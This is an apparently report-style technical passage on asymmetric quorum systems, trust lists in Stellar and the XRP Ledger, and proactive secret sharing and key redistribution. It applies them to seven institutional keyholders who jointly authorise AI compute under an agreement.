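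These figures compare ways of checking the same threshold rule. Alpos and Cachin also tested a rule that no threshold can express, for organizations with 16 to 40 members. In the smallest version, four senior members each head an area, and approval needs three of the four areas. Each approving area must supply its senior member and two of its four junior members, some of whom serve two areas. This rule has 792 minimal quorums but can be written as a short formula. The protocol ran slightly slower with the formula than with a threshold on the same number of members, partly because the leader had fewer possible quorums to wait for.

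Gnan and colleagues later tested the delays that the 2020 experiment left out. They simulated 16 servers in 16 regions worldwide, using a year of measured network delays, and ran threshold, weighted, grid and committee rules in the same software. With protection against two liars, the weighted and committee rules cut the average delay by 34 percent compared with the threshold rule. Users in Europe waited about 190 milliseconds instead of 365. The weighted and committee rules could finish with five well-connected servers, while the threshold rule needed ten. Grid rules were the slowest.

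Gnan and colleagues did not test rules built from an arbitrary list of fail-prone sets, so the 2020 figures still appear to be the best guide to those rules. Their faster set-ups also tolerated fewer liars: only two among sixteen servers, compared with five under a threshold rule. Keyholders would gain little from the extra speed, since a court may take days to consider an order. They would also need to set HotStuff's time limits in days, or the protocol would keep replacing leaders who were merely waiting for a judge.

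## Asymmetric quorum systems: each holder decides whom to distrust

The quorum systems described so far need a list of fail-prone sets that every holder accepts, and the seven holders might never agree on one. To adopt F2, the state would have to endorse a text that names both of its own bodies and its courts as possible conspirators. It is easier to imagine each holder naming only others:

| Holder | Whom it fears | Everyone it does not fear |
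|---|---|---|
| L1, L2 | {S1, S2, C}, which is F2 | {L1, L2, A1, A2} |
| S1, S2 | {A1, A2}, which is F3 | {L1, L2, S1, S2, C} |
| A1, A2 | {L1, L2, S1, S2}, which is F1 | {A1, A2, C} |
| C | {L1, L2} | {S1, S2, A1, A2, C} |

Pooling these fears gives the original list again, because the court's fear is already part of F1. That list violates Q3, so no single quorum system can be consistent and available against everything anyone fears.

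### A separate list for each holder

*Secure Protocols with Asymmetric Trust* (Damgård, Desmedt and colleagues, 2007) called a shared list unnatural because two parties may hold opposite views about a third, and a party may even have to accept a list that treats it as completely untrusted. The paper instead lets each party keep its own list. In its smallest example, party 1 distrusts party 2, party 2 distrusts party 3, and party 3 distrusts party 1. A shared list would have to include all three, which violates Q3, so the parties would need a broadcast channel to compute jointly. With separate lists, they can do so without one.

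In 2019, Cachin and Tackmann applied the idea to quorum systems. Under *asymmetric trust*, each holder has its own list of fail-prone sets and its own quorums. A holder *foresees* a corruption if all the corrupt holders belong to one fail-prone set on its list. An *asymmetric quorum system* has two properties:

- *Availability*: for every fail-prone set F on a holder's list, that holder has a quorum with no member in F.
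- *Consistency*: for any quorum Qᵢ of holder i, any quorum Qⱼ of holder j, and any coalition Fᵢⱼ whose corruption both i and j foresee, Qᵢ ∩ Qⱼ ⊈ Fᵢⱼ.

In an asymmetric quorum system, each holder has its own quorum. If a holder's quorum is everyone it does not distrust, A1 treats an order as approved once A1, A2 and C have signed it. L1 does not, because its quorum includes L2, which has not signed, and excludes the court.

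### The B3 condition

An asymmetric quorum system exists exactly when the lists satisfy *B3*:

Fᵢ ∪ Fⱼ ∪ Fᵢⱼ ≠ P

for all holders i and j, every fail-prone set Fᵢ on i's list, every fail-prone set Fⱼ on j's list, and every coalition Fᵢⱼ whose corruption both foresee. The two holders may be the same, so each holder's own list must satisfy Q3. If all the lists are identical, B3 is simply Q3. When the lists differ, B3 is easier to satisfy than Q3 for the pooled list, because Q3 also rules out three sets that come from three different holders.

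The proof is the same as for Q3, but uses each holder's own sets instead of the shared ones. If Fᵢ, Fⱼ and Fᵢⱼ together contain every holder, then by availability i has a quorum outside Fᵢ and j has a quorum outside Fⱼ. These two quorums can overlap only inside Fᵢⱼ, which both holders consider possible to corrupt, so consistency fails. Conversely, if B3 holds, each holder can use as quorums the sets P \ F, one for each fail-prone set F on its own list, and these quorums satisfy consistency and availability.

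Damgård and colleagues had reached the same condition, B3, by studying a network that delivers messages on time but has no broadcast channel and no agreed set of public keys. In such a network, B3 is necessary and sufficient for every party to be able to broadcast reliably to the honest parties who foresee the corruption, even if the sender does not.

If the parties have a broadcast channel or agreed public keys, they can compute jointly despite liars exactly when the pooled list satisfies Q2, as it does for the seven holders. Separate lists therefore give them no advantage in this case.

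### Checking the seven holders

In the example, each holder fears only one set. Any coalition that two holders both think could be corrupted is therefore inside both of their sets and adds nothing to the union. B3 fails only if two holders' sets together include everyone.

| Pair | Outside both fears, so in both quorums | Largest coalition that both fear |
|---|---|---|
| lab and state | L1, L2 | none |
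| lab and ally | A1, A2 | {S1, S2} |
| lab and court | A1, A2 | none |
| state and ally | C | none |
| state and court | S1, S2, C | none |
| ally and court | A1, A2, C | {L1, L2} |

The middle column is never empty, and two holders of the same kind distrust the same single set of holders, which does not include everyone. B3 therefore holds, although Q3 fails for the pooled list.

It would break if the allies grew a little more suspicious and came to distrust the whole home country, {L1, L2, S1, S2, C}. Their quorum would then shrink to {A1, A2}, which shares no member with the state's quorum.

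B3 can also fail because two holders distrust the same group. Suppose the lab and the court each add {A1, A2} to their lists. Each list is still acceptable by itself, but {S1, S2, C} from the lab's list, {L1, L2} from the court's and the shared {A1, A2} now cover every holder. The lab and the court both want protection from lying allies, but each still needs a quorum that excludes the other, and those two quorums have only the allies in common.

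### What consistency promises

Three of the four quorums in the example are the ones that failed when all the holders shared a list, and they still overlap in the same people. They pass now because the consistency guarantee is weaker, covering a pair of honest holders only when both anticipated the corruption that actually happened.

Only the state bodies foresee that the allies might lie. If the allies do lie and sign both versions of order 12, as in the earlier example, they complete the lab's quorum for "run" and the court's quorum for "revoke". The lab and the court then accept contradictory orders. The quorum system is still consistent by definition, because neither the lab nor the court had listed the allies as possible liars.

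Damgård and colleagues call an honest party *naive* if it did not foresee the corruption. In the weakest version of their model, a naive party has no more protection than a corrupt one. Stronger versions give it some protection, such as ensuring that the others receive its input correctly even though its own results may be wrong.

Each of the three large collusions leaves only one group that is not naive. The allies foresee F1, the lab foresees F2 and the state foresees F3. In each case, that group's quorum contains only honest holders.

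For four of the six pairs in the table, the two holders have no fear in common, so the formal guarantee applies only if nobody is corrupt. The real protection is somewhat better, because a holder can rely on itself. L1 belongs to both its own quorum and S1's, and if L1 is honest, it will not sign two versions of an order, whoever else is lying. Every pair in which one of the two holders belongs to both quorums is protected in the same way. The other two pairs are exposed, because lying allies can get the lab and the court to accept different versions of an order, and a lying court can do the same to the state and the allies.

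### How Stellar's quorums differ

Stellar, the blockchain in which each computer states its own nested thresholds, also lets participants choose whom to rely on, but it defines a quorum differently. Each participant names one or more *slices*, any one of which would be enough to convince it. According to *Deconstructing Stellar Consensus (Extended Version)* (2019), a set is a quorum if every member has a slice that lies entirely within the set. A Stellar quorum must therefore satisfy all its members, whereas an asymmetric quorum must satisfy only the holder it belongs to.

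The difference is large in the example. Let each holder's slice be everyone it does not fear, and try to build a quorum that contains A1:

1. A1's slice brings in A2 and C.
2. The court's slice brings in S1 and S2.
3. The state's slice brings in L1 and L2.

Starting from any other holder also leads to all seven, so the only Stellar quorum is the full group, and any holder can block the group by refusing. Under asymmetric trust, {A1, A2, C} is still a quorum for the allies, even though it is not one for the court.

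In *Asymmetric Trust in Distributed Systems*, Zanolini (2023) interprets a slice as an assumption about other participants' assumptions. A participant assumes that everyone in at least one of its slices is honest and has judged the others correctly. This suits an open network, where a newcomer can rely on members who know more. Asymmetric trust requires a known membership and coordination beforehand, which is easier for seven institutions named in an agreement than for an open network.

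### One chip, one rule

If the allies and the lab keep separate records, an order can be final for the allies and still undecided for the lab. But a chip either runs or does not, so it enforces one access structure for everybody. The holders therefore have to combine their separate lists of whom they distrust into a single rule, or use those lists to decide when to sign.

The simplest single rule would let compute run when any holder's quorum has signed. The allies and the court could then start it by themselves, and the chip could receive valid but contradictory orders.

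Amores-Sesar and colleagues give a better way to merge the lists. Take a quorum, replace each member with one of that member's own quorums, and combine the results. The allies' quorum {A1, A2, C} grows to {S1, S2, A1, A2, C}, because the court insists on the state bodies. The lab's quorum grows to {L1, L2, A1, A2, C}, because the allies insist on the court. The other two grow to include everyone. The merged rule is

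A1 and A2 and C and ((L1 and L2) or (S1 and S2)).

Any two of the rule's quorums share both allies and the court. No fail-prone set contains all three, so the rule prevents contradictory orders under F1, F2 or F3. But it guarantees availability under none of them, and either ally or the court can stop all compute alone. Amores-Sesar and colleagues prove that merging preserves consistency and availability whenever some honest holder has an entirely honest quorum whose members each have an entirely honest quorum. In the example, this condition holds when corruption is confined to the lab offices or to the state bodies.

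An older method, described in *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2025), would do worse here. It preserves protection only when some group of holders all foresee the corruption and the group contains a quorum for each of its members. For the seven holders, such a group exists only when nobody is corrupt, so the merged rule would require all seven signatures.

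With longer lists, the merged rule could be impractical to write out, but a chip would not need to store it. The chip could discard each signer who has no quorum among the signers, then check whether the remaining signers include a full quorum for any holder. For seven holders, that takes at most 14 checks.

The merged rule may still be politically unacceptable because it lets {S1, S2, A1, A2, C} start compute without the lab, which was the main objection to 5-of-7. If the negotiators also required a lab office and a state body, every run would need at least six signatures.

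Alternatively, the chip could keep the start rule, with each holder signing only after its own quorum had endorsed the run. Every coalition that satisfies the start rule includes a lab office and a state body, whose quorums together contain all seven holders. If those two signers were honest, a run would need endorsement from all seven.

If L1, S1 and C conspired, they could skip the procedure and start compute, because the chip would check only the start rule. A holder's private list restrains only that holder, so it cannot replace a rule on the chip. Private lists would fit better where holders keep separate records, for example of how much the lab has used of its quarterly allowance.

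### Choosing from a menu

Somebody has to check B3 before the holders can rely on it. Damgård and colleagues assume that every party publishes its list, and they see no great difficulty in this, since agreeing on a shared list would also mean discussing suspicions openly. Governments may disagree, because an ally that fears a conspiracy between the lab and the state might not want to say so in a published annex.

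Amores-Sesar and colleagues describe a trusted third party that collects the lists, checks B3 and sends everyone the result. But the result includes all the lists, so each holder would still learn whom the others distrust. If each holder knows only its own list, nobody can run the check, and asking the others is unreliable because corrupt holders can lie about their lists. Because the lab fears the court, a court that wanted to obstruct the agreement could make B3 fail by claiming to fear everybody else.

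Participants need compatible assumptions before they can work together to agree on compatible assumptions, which Senn and Cachin (2025) call a Catch-22 in *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes*. They solve it with a fixed set of lists that are already compatible, from which each participant chooses one without consulting anyone.

The menu comes from a grid like the earlier one with sites and operating systems. For compute, the two attributes could be the holder's country and its kind of institution, with exactly one holder for each combination. Each holder chooses the attribute that it considers the better predictor of corruption. If the chosen attribute has *k* values, the holder's list covers

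- everyone who has certain values of the attribute, where the number of those values is less than k/3
- for each remaining value, less than one sixth of the holders who have it.

Suppose there are 28 holders, one from each of four kinds of institution in each of seven countries. A holder who chooses "institution" is prepared for the corruption of all seven holders of one kind, such as the courts, plus one holder of each of the other three kinds, ten in all. A holder who chooses "country" is prepared for the corruption of all eight holders in two countries, but none elsewhere.

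One such list satisfies Q3 because no three of its fail-prone sets include every holder. Each set completely covers fewer than a third of the values, so at least one value is not completely covered by any of the three. The strays from the three sets include fewer than half of the holders with that value, so the rest are outside all three sets. For two holders who choose different attributes, Senn and Cachin bound the sizes of the sets in B3 and show that their union contains fewer than *n* holders.

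They then compare the largest corruption each list covers with an ordinary threshold, n > 3f. Applying their formula to several grids gives the following:

| Grid | Threshold | Holder who chooses "institution" | Holder who chooses "country" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 holders: 4 kinds, 4 countries | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 28 holders: 4 kinds, 7 countries | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| 49 holders: 7 kinds, 7 countries | 16 | 19 | 19 |

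In very large grids, the number of corrupt holders each list covers approaches four ninths of all holders, compared with one third for a threshold. With two attributes that have equally many values, the smallest grid that beats the threshold has 25 holders, and it does so only after an adjustment to the formula. A grid with three attributes of four values each has 64 holders, and each list covers 22 corrupt holders, compared with 21 for a threshold.

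As with the earlier grids, the lists that allow larger totals leave out some small coalitions. With 28 holders, the "country" list does not cover three corrupt holders in three different countries. With 49 holders, the asymmetric lists cover fewer corrupt holders than the 24 of the earlier grid, but they allow for isolated corrupt holders that the grid does not. A holder who chooses "country" can tolerate two corrupt countries and one corrupt holder in each of the other five, even if those five holders are all different kinds of institution.

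The seven holders could not use the menu. Senn and Cachin assume that each attribute has at least four values, because an attribute with fewer does not let a list describe any more failures. Two attributes therefore require at least 16 holders. The grid must also have no gaps, a restriction they hope to lift in future work.

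## What asymmetric trust can and cannot achieve

Lists that satisfy B3 are compatible with one another, but they do not protect every honest holder. A holder's protection depends on which holders turn out to be corrupt and whether the members of its quorum also foresaw that corruption.

### Naive holders, wise holders and guilds

Cachin and Tackmann call an honest holder *wise* if its trust assumptions allowed for the corruption that actually occurred, and *naive* otherwise. Most of their protocols' guarantees hold only for wise holders.

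A wise holder can still be harmed by another holder's naivety. In one of their examples, five holders keep copies of a record, and holders 2 and 4 are corrupt. Holder 3 had allowed for that pair, but holder 1 expected at most one other holder to be corrupt. Holder 1 updates the record and stops once everyone except holder 3 has acknowledged the change. When holder 3 later checks the record, holders 2 and 4 send it the old version, which matches its own copy. Those three holders are a quorum for holder 3, so it accepts the old version. If the record were a list of revoked licenses and the update added one, holder 3 would go on treating that license as valid.

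The early protocols required a *guild* for stronger guarantees. A guild is a group of wise holders that contains a quorum for each of its members, so the members can rely entirely on one another. The seven holders have a guild only when none of them is corrupt.

Requiring a guild also removes the reason for having separate lists. In *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust*, Amores-Sesar and colleagues prove that whenever a guild exists, a single shared list derived from the separate ones would also have covered the corruption. Adopting that list gives naive holders protection they lacked, without any loss to wise holders.

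### Depth

The same paper replaces the two kinds of honest holder with a scale called *depth*:

- Every honest holder has depth at least 0.
- A holder has depth at least 1 if everyone in one of its quorums is honest.
- A holder has depth at least 2 if everyone in one of its quorums has depth at least 1, and so on.

A holder's depth is the highest number it reaches. Naive holders have depth 0, wise holders have depth 1 or more, and members of a guild have infinite depth.

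In the example of differing fears, each holder's quorum is everyone it does not fear. The depths are then as follows.

| Corrupt holders | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, lab and state | court | allies | nobody |
| F2, state and court | allies | lab | nobody |
| F3, allies | lab, court | state | nobody |
| {L1, L2} | state | court | allies |
| {S1, S2} | court | allies | lab |

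In the fourth row, both lab offices are corrupt. The allies' quorum {A1, A2, C} and the court's quorum {S1, S2, A1, A2, C} are still honest, so the allies and the court have depth at least 1. The allies reach depth 2 because their quorum contains only themselves and the court. The court does not reach depth 2 because its quorum includes the state bodies, which trusted the lab.

At least one holder has depth 1 in all 23 cases on the pooled list, including the case where no holder is corrupt. At least one has depth 2 in only seven of those cases, and none reaches depth 3 unless all seven holders are honest.

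### What each depth allows

*Consistent broadcast* is the simplest useful task. Suppose the lab must tell the other holders which of two data centres will receive its quarterly allowance:

1. The lab sends its instruction to every holder.
2. Each honest holder repeats the first version it receives to everyone else.
3. A holder accepts a version once everyone in one of its quorums has repeated it.

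Two holders with depth 1 cannot accept different versions of the lab's instruction. Both holders' trust assumptions allowed for the corruption that occurred, so their quorums share an honest holder, who repeated only one version. If the lab is honest, every holder with depth 1 accepts its instruction. If the lab names different data centres to different holders, some of them may wait forever. That is tolerable here because the stuck allowance belongs to the lab that cheated.

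Waiting forever is more serious when the order is a revocation, because holders who never learn of it may keep renewing the license. *Reliable broadcast* also guarantees that if one holder accepts an order, the others do too. The usual method has a second round, in which holders announce that they are ready to accept. A holder makes this announcement once every member of one of its quorums has repeated the order, or once at least one member of each of its quorums has announced that it is ready.

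Depth 1 is not enough for this. Amores-Sesar and colleagues give an example with six holders, of whom 5 and 6 are corrupt:

- Holders 1 and 2 both have the quorums {3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}.
- Holder 3 has the quorum {3, 5, 6}.
- Holder 4 has the quorum {4, 5, 6}.

Holders 1 and 2 have depth 1 because 3 and 4 are honest. Suppose holder 5 issues a revocation, and 5 and 6 follow the procedure with holders 2 and 4 but send nothing to anyone else. Holder 2 hears from 4, 5 and 6 and accepts the revocation. Holder 1 hears nothing from 5 or 6. It also hears nothing from 3, a member of its honest quorum, because 3 listens only to itself and the two corrupt holders. The proof covers protocols in which holders respond only to the sender and to members of their own quorums.

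*Consensus* is harder still, because the holders may start with different proposals, such as "run" and "revoke" for order 12. *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* gives a protocol in which each round has several stages of voting, after which at most one proposal is still favoured. The holders then reveal a shared random coin, and if it matches the favoured proposal, as it does half the time, they can settle on that proposal. The protocol needs no time limits, so a slow court would not disrupt it, but a trusted dealer must distribute shares of the coins in advance, using Benaloh and Leichter's method.

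Each stage of waiting requires more depth, because a holder can be sure of finishing a stage only if everyone in one of its quorums finished the previous one. Under the paper's guarantees, holders with depth 8 complete the voting and holders with depth 9 obtain the coin. Every holder with depth 9 reaches a decision if at least one holder has depth 10.

The table gives the lowest depth at which a known protocol works while each holder keeps its own list.

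| Task | Keyholder decision | If all lists are public | If each holder knows only its own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent broadcast | the lab assigns its own allowance | 1 | 1 |
| Reliable broadcast | the court revokes a license | 3 | 3 |
| Consensus | the holders choose between "run" and "revoke" | 10 | infinite |

Lower depths may be possible. *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) states that reliable broadcast and consensus both need a depth of at least 2. It cites the 2025 paper for this, but that paper proves the bound only for reliable broadcast and leaves the minimum depth for consensus open.

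The last two rows are discouraging for the seven holders. If even one holder is corrupt, no holder reaches depth 3, so the known protocols for revocation and consensus guarantee nothing in the cases the holders worry about.

A standard protocol may fail when each participant uses its own quorums, so each protocol needs a new proof and may need extra steps. *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a three-round procedure for collecting everyone's inputs. Under a threshold rule, all honest participants finish with a large set of inputs in common, but with separate quorums they can finish without one.

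### One shared system does as well

In July 2026, Amores-Sesar and colleagues proved in *Symmetry all the way down* that separate lists give no advantage for tasks that need depth 2 or more. If the lists satisfy B3, the merged rule described earlier is a shared quorum system that withstands every corruption leaving at least one holder with depth 2.

To see why, recall that merging replaces each member of a quorum with one of that member's own quorums. If a holder has depth 2, it has a quorum Q whose members all foresaw the corruption.

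*Consistency.* Take any two merged quorums, M and M′.

1. The quorum that grew into M shares a member x with Q, because any two quorums overlap. Likewise, the quorum that grew into M′ shares a member y with Q.
2. M contains one of x's own quorums, and M′ contains one of y's.
3. Both x and y foresaw the corruption, so those two quorums share an honest holder. M and M′ therefore share one too.

*Availability.* Every member of Q has an honest quorum. Replacing each member with that quorum gives a merged quorum in which everyone is honest.

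The holders can then use any standard protocol for revocation or consensus, and all the honest ones get correct results. If the lab offices are corrupt, for example, even the state bodies, which have depth 0, get correct results. Depth 2 is therefore enough when the lists are public. The higher figures of 3 and 10 apply only to protocols that keep the lists separate.

The method requires the extra checking described earlier, at most two quorum checks per holder. The paper argues that overhead of this order is unavoidable, because the method has to work whichever holder turns out to have depth 2.

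No such method exists for depth 1. The paper proves this with three holders who distrust one another in a circle, as in the smallest example of Damgård and colleagues. Whichever one is corrupt, one of the other two still has an honest quorum and so has depth 1. A shared system would have to withstand the corruption of any one of the three, which Q3 rules out. The example with seven holders would also work as a proof, since F1, F2 and F3 each leave somebody with depth 1 and together include everyone.

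### What is left for separate lists

If the holders will publish their lists, they can merge them once and use a single rule. The lists would still help in the negotiations, because nobody would have to endorse anyone else's suspicions. But the merged rule may be worse than one the negotiators could have chosen directly. For the seven holders, the merged rule is consistent and available in only the seven cases that leave someone with depth 2. A 5-of-7 quorum rule covers those and every other corruption of up to two holders, 29 cases in all. The chip could still enforce the start rule, with 5-of-7 used only for the holders' shared records.

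The paper's example has the same pattern. With its five participants' separate lists, one participant has depth 1 even when three of the five are corrupt. But a participant has depth 2 only when at most one of the five is corrupt, and an ordinary four-of-five rule would also handle those cases.

Separate lists keep an advantage over a shared list only for tasks like consistent broadcast, and only if corrupt holders can lie. If corrupt holders can only stop responding, a shared list always does at least as well, according to an earlier result by Senn and Cachin that Amores-Sesar and colleagues cite. Consistent broadcast is still useful because, as Amores-Sesar and colleagues point out, several systems already use it as a building block to avoid needing consensus.

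The advantage for the seven holders is slight. Of the 23 cases on the pooled list, 17 involve at most two corrupt holders, so 5-of-7 covers them too. The other six are F1, F2 and the four trios within F1. In each, the only holders with depth 1 are the two allies or the two lab offices. Consistent broadcast would stop those two from accepting different versions of an order, but they already had the same list.

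If the holders keep their lists private, the theorem still guarantees that a suitable shared system exists, but nobody yet knows how they could construct it. If one ally refused to publish its list, the whole group would therefore be limited to the last column of the table, where the known consensus protocol needs infinite depth.

### Trust lists on the XRP Ledger

Two large payment networks have let participants choose whom to trust. Neither uses the quorum systems described above, so their difficulties are partly due to their own designs, but they give some idea of how much freedom participants had in practice.

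On the XRP Ledger, each server lists the servers whose votes it counts. It treats a batch of transactions as final when 80 percent of its list has approved it. If two lists overlap too little, their owners may finalize contradictory batches. Researchers have raised their estimates of the necessary overlap several times:

- The network's white paper of 2014 put it at 20 percent.
- Armknecht and colleagues raised it to more than 40 percent in 2015.
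- Chase and MacBrough (2018), in *Analysis of the XRP Ledger Consensus Protocol*, raised it to more than 90 percent.

The first two figures assume that a corrupt server cannot tell different servers different things. Chase and MacBrough, who worked at Ripple, the company behind the network, dropped that assumption and allowed for up to 20 percent of each list to be corrupt. For two lists of equal size, their figure of more than 90 percent is the sum of three parts. The protocol is safe if more than 50 percent of the second list is honest servers that approved the batch, since those servers will then never abandon it. Another 20 percent may not have approved it, and 20 percent may have lied about approving it.

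An overlap of just over 60 percent would prevent two contradictory batches with the same number. The rest of the requirement comes from how this protocol recovers when servers disagree, and Chase and MacBrough proposed a replacement, Cobalt, that needs only the lower figure. The seven holders would find even that hard to meet, because no two groups among them trust more than three holders in common, out of five on the longer list.

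Even a 99 percent overlap does not guarantee that the network keeps working. Chase and MacBrough describe 102 honest servers with two lists of 101 members each:

- Servers 1 to 51 use a list of servers 1 to 101, and all back one version of the ledger.
- Servers 52 to 102 use a list of servers 2 to 102, and all back another version.

On each list, 51 of the 101 members support the version that the list's users already prefer, so neither side switches and the network stays stuck until somebody intervenes by hand. Cachin and Tackmann conclude that the protocol can get stuck unless all the lists are identical.

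Identical lists do not remove the danger entirely. Working from Ripple's source code, Amores-Sesar, Cachin and Mićić (2020) found in *Security Analysis of Ripple Consensus* that one lying server could halt the network even when every server used the same list.

In practice, the lists were nearly identical. When Chase and MacBrough wrote, everyone was advised to trust the same five servers and could add one more, usually their own. They proved that this arrangement was safe and could always resume once messages arrived on time and no server was faulty. In 2025, Amores-Sesar and colleagues still described the network as relying on a recommended list from one publisher, which brought some centralization. Seven governments and companies might choose more independently than server operators do, but a treaty secretariat that circulated a model list could make their lists nearly identical too.

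### Stellar's dependence on a few nodes

Kim, Kwon and Kim (2019), in *Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?*, collected the slices that Stellar's participants used in January 2019. The network had 62 validators, the computers that vote on transactions, and 18 of them were offline. The Stellar foundation ran three of the others, and every slice included at least one of those three.

Kim and colleagues then simulated the failure of any two foundation validators. In each case, all the others eventually stopped. For one pair, the number of failed validators, including those already offline, rose from 20 to 48, then 60, then 62, as each validator that stopped deprived others of votes they needed. Participants had separately picked the best-known names or organizations they did business with, and almost nobody had chosen to make the foundation indispensable to the whole network.

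The network halted in May 2019. According to *The security of the Coordicide* (2022), it had become unstable after adding too many new nodes in a short time, and the crash of two nodes then brought it down. A fault caused this loss of availability, and there was no sign of an attack.

The measurements by Kim and colleagues describe the network in early 2019, and participants can change their slices at any time. But over a month of weekly checks, 53 of the 62 validators never changed theirs. Keyholders could be just as slow to revise their lists, even after an election or a change of alliance had made their old suspicions out of date.

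## Changing the holders or the rule

Most of the seven holders would change during a 20-year agreement, as judges retire, governments lose elections and companies merge. The parties might also want to change the rule. An adversary structure describes who could be corrupt at one moment, but over 20 years an adversary can corrupt one holder after another and keep everything it steals.

### Corruption that accumulates

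Suppose an intruder copies L1's share in the first year, S1's in the second and the court's in the third, losing access each time the victim cleans its computers. Only one holder is corrupt at a time, but {L1, S1, C} is authorized, so by the third year the intruder can rebuild the key. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) describes the same threat to any service that leaves its shares unchanged for years.

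Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) introduced this kind of opponent, now called a *mobile adversary*, in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*. In each round it can corrupt up to a fixed fraction of the machines in a network and then move to others, so every machine may be corrupt at some point. The model assumes that defenders detect infected machines as fast as the adversary infects new ones.

*On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov, Nikova and Preneel, 2007) extends the idea to general adversary structures. The corrupt coalition can change from one period to the next, but it must always be in the adversary structure. For example, an adversary could control F1 one year and F2 the next. Neither coalition can start compute, but together they include L1, S1 and C.

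Suppose each holder has a 5 percent chance each year, independently of the others, of having its share copied. After ten years, the chance that the stolen shares satisfy the start rule is about 20 percent. If shares stolen in one year were useless in the next, the chance over the same ten years would be about 0.5 percent.

### Refreshing the shares

Holders can make old shares useless by *refreshing* them, which means replacing every share without changing the key. They share the number zero under the same rule and add the result to what they already have. With the earlier shares of the key 7, modulo 11, a refresh might look like this:

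| | L1 and L2, each | S1 and S2, each | C | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share of 7 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of zero | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| New share of 7 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The new shares of L1, S1 and C add up to 18, which is 7 modulo 11, the same key as before. An intruder who copied 4 from L1 and 9 from S1 before the refresh, then 8 from the court after it, gets 21, which is 10 modulo 11. That is the key plus the 3 that the refresh added to the court's share. Since the 3 was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, the intruder learns nothing about the key.

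Under a threshold rule, the holders add a random polynomial whose value at 0 is zero. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) gave the standard version.

No single holder should choose the shares of zero, because it could then update any share it had stolen. Each holder therefore deals its own set, and every holder adds the shares it receives to its existing share. The holders must also check that each set shares zero, since a set that shared 1 would change the key to 8. This check is easy to get wrong. Nikov and colleagues recount an attack on a scheme that published too much information for the check. An intruder who had once copied a share could use that information to work out the part of the new share needed to recover the secret.

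An adversary who controls a holder during the refresh sees both the holder's old share and its new one, so that holder counts as corrupt in both periods. A holder who misses the refresh is left with an old share that can't be combined with the others' new shares. If the court were closed that week, it could not help sign anything until the other holders helped it recover a current share.

Refreshing also depends on deletion. If the court leaves its old 5 in a backup, an intruder who finds it years later can add it to the stolen 4 and 9. In *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures*, Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026) note that no scheme on ordinary computers can avoid this. They show that holders with quantum computers could avoid it using advanced cryptographic tools, but institutions that need a system soon can't rely on that.

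If the holders sign separately, they have no shares to refresh. Each can generate a new signing key, but the chips then need the new public key. If the old key alone can authorize the new one, a thief who has copied the old key can register a key of their own. Someone else must therefore confirm the change, which gives them a say in who the holders are.

### Moving the key to new holders

Refreshing keeps the same rule. Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, give the example of the United Nations, where the number of votes needed for a majority rises as countries join. Their method moves a key to a new rule, new holders or both, without rebuilding it:

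1. Each member of an authorized coalition treats its share as a secret and splits it among the new holders under the new rule.
2. Each new holder combines the pieces it receives into one new share.
3. The old holders erase their shares and the pieces.

Suppose the parties want to transfer the key to three inspectors, any two of whom may use it. L1, S1 and C each split their original share (4, 9 and 5, respectively) among the inspectors using a random line, as in Shamir's scheme.

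| | Inspector 1 | Inspector 2 | Inspector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 splits 4, using 4 + x | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| S1 splits 9, using 9 + 5x | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| C splits 5, using 5 + 8x | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Sum: the new share | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The three lines add up to 7 + 3x, so the inspectors end up with the shares from the first example of Shamir's scheme, and nobody has seen the secret, 7.

The original method works only if the old holders split the right numbers. If the court split 6 instead of 5, the inspectors would share the key 8. Wong, Wang and Wing (2002), in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Threshold Sharing Schemes*, point out that a simple check would miss this, because the court's pieces would be consistent with one another. In their solution, the old holders keep a commitment to the key itself, and the new holders check that the old shares add up to it. For a BLS signing key, the public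 key on the chips could serve as that commitment.

Former holders who keep their shares can still rebuild the old key. Desmedt and Jajodia show that they can no longer do so once any blocking coalition deletes its shares, because the remaining holders are then unauthorized. Under the start rule, both lab offices together would be enough, as would the court and one ally. If the rule is safe and the corrupt holders at the time all belong to one fail-prone set, the honest holders always form a blocking coalition.

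Outsiders still can't confirm that anyone has deleted their old shares. The alternative is to create a new key and have the chips reject the old one, which makes the old shares useless for signing licenses. A new key protects model weights less well, because even if the lab encrypts them again, anyone who kept a copy of the old encrypted file can still open it with the old shares.

### Choosing a holder is a way to sign

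Suppose S1 and S2 may together appoint the holder of C and replace that person at any time. The coalition {L1, S1, S2} does not satisfy the start rule, because neither the court nor the allies have approved. But S1 and S2 can install a court keyholder who has promised to sign, and L1, S1 and the new keyholder can then start compute. In effect, {L1, S1, S2} is authorized. All three belong to F1, so the start rule is no longer safe against F1.

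Economists have a way to describe such powers. Karos and Peters, in *Indirect control and power in mutual control structures*, study firms that own one another's stock. For each player, they list the coalitions that control it, which amounts to a separate access structure for each player. Designers of a compute agreement could do the same for each holder, then test any coalition X as follows:

1. Start with the members of X.
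2. Add every holder whom the current group can appoint or replace.
3. Repeat until the group stops growing, and call the result R(X).

The *effective rule* authorizes X whenever R(X) satisfies the written rule. Safety then means

R(F) ∉ Γ for every fail-prone set F.

In the example, R(F1) is {L1, L2, S1, S2, C}, the home-country group that the designers left off their list to preserve Q2. The appointment clause undoes that choice, because if F1 can be corrupt, this larger group can be too.

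The effective rule replaces "C" in the formula with "C or (S1 and S2)" and authorizes 54 coalitions instead of 45. Powers can form a chain. If S1 also appoints the head of S2, L1 and S1 can together start compute without anyone else.

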